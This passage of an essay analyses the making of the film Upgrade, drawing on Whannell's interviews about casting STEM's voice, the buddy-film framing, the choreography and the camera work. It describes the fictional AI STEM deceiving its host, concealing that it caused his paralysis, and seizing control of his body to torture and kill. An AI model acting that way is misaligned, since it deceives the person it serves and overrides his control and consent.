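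The villain Fisk, who also has implants, represents a related fear. In Rue Morgue's *Exclusive “UPGRADE” Interview, Pt. 2*, Whannell called him "a new version of a racist", or a "tech-ist", who believes that people with technology in their bodies are superior to everyone else. He gave Fisk combat boots and a polo shirt for "kind of a neo-Nazi look". He cast Benedict Hardie, who is slim and doesn't look tough, because Hardie could play a man who matter-of-factly thinks he is better. This time Whannell raised the concern about technology himself, since the interviewer had only remarked on the unusual casting.

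Fisk is one of Whannell's more original ideas. An ordinary racist is wrong about the facts, but an implant really could make one person stronger or quicker than another. Fisk wrongly thinks his greater abilities make him worth more than other people. Others may be tempted to think the same if implants become common and expensive, though Whannell didn't discuss who could afford them. Automation has only made Grey's skills less valuable, but Fisk would have seen Grey himself as an inferior kind of person before the operation.

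## How he designed STEM's voice and its relationship with Grey

Whannell knew exactly how a machine that turns on people should sound, though he never explained why one might do so. STEM has no face, and the only body it uses is Grey's, so viewers know it mainly as a voice.

### Casting by ear

Whannell held ordinary auditions for STEM's voice, except that the camera pointed at the actors' feet. He told The Spool that he wanted only to hear them and never knew what they looked like. In an interview with Eclipse Magazine for the American opening, he said these were the only audition tapes he'd ever seen "where I was looking at somebody's shoes". The method was sensible because a director who sees an actor look sinister may think the voice sounds sinister too, even when it is merely polite.

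Whannell wanted a voice for STEM "that embodied the sociopathy of this character". It should seem pleasant, like Alexa, but with "something underneath it". He thought people were good at detecting such layers. For example, he thinks "don't get snippy with me!" when his car's navigation system tells him that he has missed his turnoff and should please turn around.

The example undercuts his point, because the car isn't annoyed. Whannell even said that he reads passive aggression "into" it, so he is supplying the aggression himself. Imagined malice is just as useful to a film-maker, since an actor can keep his voice level and let the audience imagine the rest. But reading emotion into a voice would be a bad way to judge a real assistant, because someone who hears spite in a satnav could just as easily hear kindness in a program that has none.

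Simon Maiden won the part. Whannell told The Spool that he said "yeah" when he heard Maiden's voice, and told Eclipse Magazine that Maiden's rapport with Logan Marshall-Green stood out when the two sat down together at a callback. Whannell probably called Maiden back for his voice and then cast him because of that rapport.

Eclipse Magazine's interviewer said Maiden reminded him of Douglas Rain, the voice of HAL 9000, the soft-spoken ship's computer that kills its crew in 2001: A Space Odyssey (1968). Whannell told the story about the shoes without accepting or rejecting the comparison. He mentioned HAL himself to Chicago Film, but only to show how long AI had been in films, and said he was trying to "contemporize" it. Viewers in 1968 had no talking computers at home, but by 2018 Whannell's daughter was giving orders to one. He told Birth.Movies.Death. that David Cronenberg's body horror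 had commented on the technology of the 1980s, and he wondered what Cronenberg would have done with smartphones and Alexa.

### Maiden in the next room

Whannell had Maiden perform STEM's voice live during filming, though film-makers often add a disembodied voice afterwards. Maiden stayed out of Marshall-Green's sight and spoke to him through an earpiece. This let the two interrupt each other, and Whannell told The Spool he wanted their rapport to be "of the moment". The earpiece would be visible on camera, so he made it a prop and decided that in 2046 everyone wears a phone in the ear. This also suits the story, because a man wearing a phone can talk with no one beside him and not attract attention. The crew couldn't hear Maiden on set, and Marshall-Green told Rue Morgue that they were "just watching a dude talk to himself".

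Maiden had his own booth, and Marshall-Green didn't really see him until they were standing in a queue and Maiden nudged him. Until then he had known Maiden as a voice that scored his takes. "That was a five," Maiden would say in STEM's calm tones. "I give that one an eight." Marshall-Green called him an asshole, then said he had loved everything Maiden did. They were joking, but Marshall-Green was experiencing a mild version of what happens to Grey, because a very calm stranger he couldn't see was commenting on how he used his body.

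### A buddy film with one body

At SXSW, Marshall-Green told SlashFilm that Upgrade was "a buddy tale", with technology as Thelma and the rest of us as Louise. Whannell then called it "oddly like a buddy cop film", except that one of the cops is a voice in your head. Marshall-Green added that the voice is also trying to kill you. By June, Marshall-Green had shortened this for Rue Morgue to "a buddy-cop, head-on-a-stick story", which made Whannell laugh.

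Whannell told Pollard in 2019 that he had loved buddy cop films in his video-shop years and that some of their conventions "wanted to come out here". In these films, two partners who can't stand each other have to solve a case together. Whannell felt it was natural for STEM, a chip at the forefront of technology, to argue with Grey, a self-professed Luddite. He described the pair as "bickering and wanting to get along".

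That is true of Grey, but STEM only needs Grey to go along with it. The buddy-film genre helps hide this, because bickering in these films shows that the partners are being honest with each other, and viewers expect them to end up friends. STEM bickers with Grey while concealing that it arranged for him to be paralysed. Whannell told Pollard that the humour came out naturally and he didn't fight it. He didn't say he had planned it as a disguise.

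SlashFilm's interviewer called the film a murderous take on Spike Jonze's Her (2013), in which a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system. Whannell laughed and agreed that it was "a murderous, sci-fi-action version of Her". He probably just liked the line, since he had written his first draft before Jonze's film reached cinemas. When Eclipse Magazine asked about influences, he listed The Terminator, Scanners, The Fly and other films he grew up with, but not Her.

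### Grey's permission

Whannell found Grey's condition before the implant frightening. He told Lynch, in *Interview with Leigh Whannell*, that Grey relies on machines for everything and "in a way he's already dead". Whannell was expressing a fear more than describing life with quadriplegia. Marshall-Green, who prepared for the role with a quadriplegic man in Santa Barbara, told Wixson that the two of them drove wheelchairs for a mile, over highways, on a trip that included a visit to the man's doctor. But Grey seems to share Whannell's view, since he has tried to kill himself, and that makes him unlikely to examine the offer of an implant closely.

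The chip lets Grey walk again, but Whittaker pointed out to Whannell that Grey isn't quite as in charge as he seems, because he tells STEM to move his hand rather than moving it himself. He therefore delegates every step to STEM, even on a quiet day. In the first fight, STEM asks permission to choose the movements as well as carry them out. Grey can say yes or no, but if he says yes, he can't choose what STEM does.

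Marshall-Green told The AU Review that he played Grey as lagging behind his own body in the first fight, then "along for the ride" and a little cocky in the second, when he helps STEM by looking ahead. Marshall-Green saw this as an anti-hero growing into "a little bit of a hero". But around this point Grey also lets STEM torture a man to death to get a name, so he is growing more comfortable giving STEM permission as the things he permits get worse.

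Grey then loses the choice of whether to let STEM control his body. He goes to the hacker because he will otherwise be paralysed again, and STEM tells him only afterwards that it can now use his body without his permission. He later drives a knife through his own hand to stop STEM.

Lynch suggested that Grey with the chip was in a "perpetual car crash", with someone else controlling his body. "Exactly," said Whannell. "And at first he thinks he's in control." Whannell often agreed with his interviewers, but he had made the same point to The Spool when asked only about revenge films. As Upgrade goes on, he said, "you realize the chip is the thing to be afraid of", not the bad guys.

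### Less robot, more perfect

Whannell wrote in the script that Grey moves in a strange and stilted way once he has the chip. He told The Spool that a writer puts down a sentence like that and "suddenly a hundred people have a migraine" trying to film it, a group that included him this time.

On their first phone call, Whannell told Marshall-Green, "I want your body to be doing something different than your head." There was a long silence, and Whannell wondered whether he had put him off. Then Marshall-Green said "cool". Whannell told The Hollywood News he later found out that his line about the body and head had made Marshall-Green want the part.

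His later instructions don't quite match. He asked the stunt team for "clipped and robotic" fights in which the fighters took the path of least resistance. But in his notes on Marshall-Green's backyard videos, he told the actor not to robot dance or look like C-3PO, the stiff-jointed robot in Star Wars. "Forget robots and think perfection," he said, with people in mind who are very good at yoga and stand a little better than everyone else. The two instructions are consistent if "robotic" meant wasting no effort, because a man who takes the shortest route to every blow looks mechanical even when his joints are loose.

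Whannell reasoned that a computer chip "wouldn't want a human to be robotic". This is one of his better ideas about AI. Film robots walk stiffly because their bodies are stiff, but STEM has a human body. It also wants to become human, so it has good reason to move well.

Marshall-Green trained with a movement coach from Cirque du Soleil, who stretched him and straightened his back before a month of fight choreography. He told Rue Morgue that they wanted to avoid anything "bricklike" and be "more bamboo". To keep his face from moving with his body, he tickled it lightly before each run-through. At home, he worked separately on Grey's feelings.

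They soon realised they could define STEM's posture by giving Grey the opposite one. Grey starts the film hunched, and Whannell told Chicago Film that he walks as if "making himself smaller". He is then still while paralysed, and later STEM holds his back perfectly straight. Whannell hoped viewers would be able to trace these changes by the end of the film. Standing properly hurt Marshall-Green, who hadn't known how bad his own posture was and spent weekends lying on his front watching films to recover. Whannell hunched over to demonstrate his own posture and said that, as a writer, he spends his "whole life like this".

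The clearest outward sign that Grey no longer controls his body is that he looks better. Someone meeting him for the first time would think the treatment had gone well.

### No suit, and a camera that moves with him

Whannell's agent wanted the hero in a suit. "He's not Iron Man," Whannell told Whittaker, and complained that people in cinema are always pushing you towards the visual. He was less interested in a metal gun arm than in "the biomechanics where flesh and machinery squish together". Without a suit, he needed another way to remind viewers that Grey wasn't controlling his own movements, so he used the camera.

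This was the technique from Stefan Duscio's music video, with the iPhone hidden under Marshall-Green's clothes. The camera locked on to an app on the phone, so when he bent backwards, the camera tipped back with him. On screen his body stays fairly steady while the room swings around it. An operator following an actor by eye has to react to his movements and usually keeps the floor level. Because this camera does neither, Grey looks as though something were carrying him.

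Whannell worried that the camera technique would make people sick. He also used it outside the fights, when Grey crawls down a corridor, and he told Lynch that on set he kept wondering whether it would give the audience vertigo. He therefore used only "a little" at a time, as he explained in Allen's *Lateral Momentum*. He also didn't want the camera to supply the excitement, saying, "Don't let the camera do the fighting for you." After the first screenings, he told Lynch that people were responding most to "all the stuff I was afraid of".

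Whannell kept the surroundings plain so that STEM's voice would stand out. He told The Hollywood News that a future room is more striking if it looks like an ordinary room with one piece of technology changed. "A couch is a couch," he said. He made exceptions, including police drones and men with guns built into their arms, but none of these talk to Grey from inside his head. The interviewer from Birth.Movies.Death. said that he and his companions "practically high-fived" when Grey first hears STEM, about half an hour into the film. Whannell was delighted and said a horror director lives for the noise an audience makes at such moments.

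### The kitchen fight

These elements first appear together when Grey breaks into the house of Serk, one of the men who attacked him and Asha. Serk comes home, finds him and starts beating him. Grey has only recently regained the use of his limbs and is no fighter. STEM offers to take over, and Grey agrees.

Grey's body then fights extremely well. It breaks plates over Serk's head while Grey's face, which STEM doesn't control, shows his horror. In one shot he says, "Oh, God!" The camera tips and turns with his torso, which makes the blows look smooth and effortless. The fight ends when Grey's body kills Serk.

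Whannell had written this as a brutal scene in the style of The Bourne Identity, and told Rue Morgue he "had no idea that scene was funny" until he saw the dailies, the raw footage from each day's shooting. He gave all the credit to Marshall-Green's comic timing. Marshall-Green thought it worked because they were "playing it real", and because Maiden was talking to him throughout. A year later, Whannell gave Pollard a slightly different account, saying the humour came out naturally as he wrote. Whannell may have been thinking of the arguments between Grey and STEM, which a writer can hear in his head, whereas the joke in the kitchen depends on seeing Marshall-Green's face and hands at the same time.

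For the same reason, he needed his lead actor in the shot. Francisco reported in *How 'Upgrade' Staged Its Crazy Robotic Fight Scenes* that there were no stunt doubles, but Whannell told Eclipse Magazine that he used stuntmen "very rarely". Whannell's version is right, because Marshall-Green told Rue Morgue that his double, Chris Weir, did a shot in which a knife goes through a prosthetic head. They had only two chances to get the shot, and Marshall-Green didn't want to ruin it.

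Whannell remembered having about four hours to shoot a whole fight, where a Bond film might take a week or two. He thought they got three takes of this fight, and his producer kept shouting at everyone to hurry. Until then, neither he nor Marshall-Green had known whether the idea would work.

The comedy also affects how viewers judge STEM. Whannell told Birth.Movies.Death. that when the action started he wanted people to think "let's do this!", and the kitchen scene makes that easy. Serk is a murderer, Grey is about to die, and the voice in Grey's head is polite and has asked his permission. A viewer who cheers has accepted STEM's help for the same reasons Grey did, and knows no more than he does about what STEM wants.
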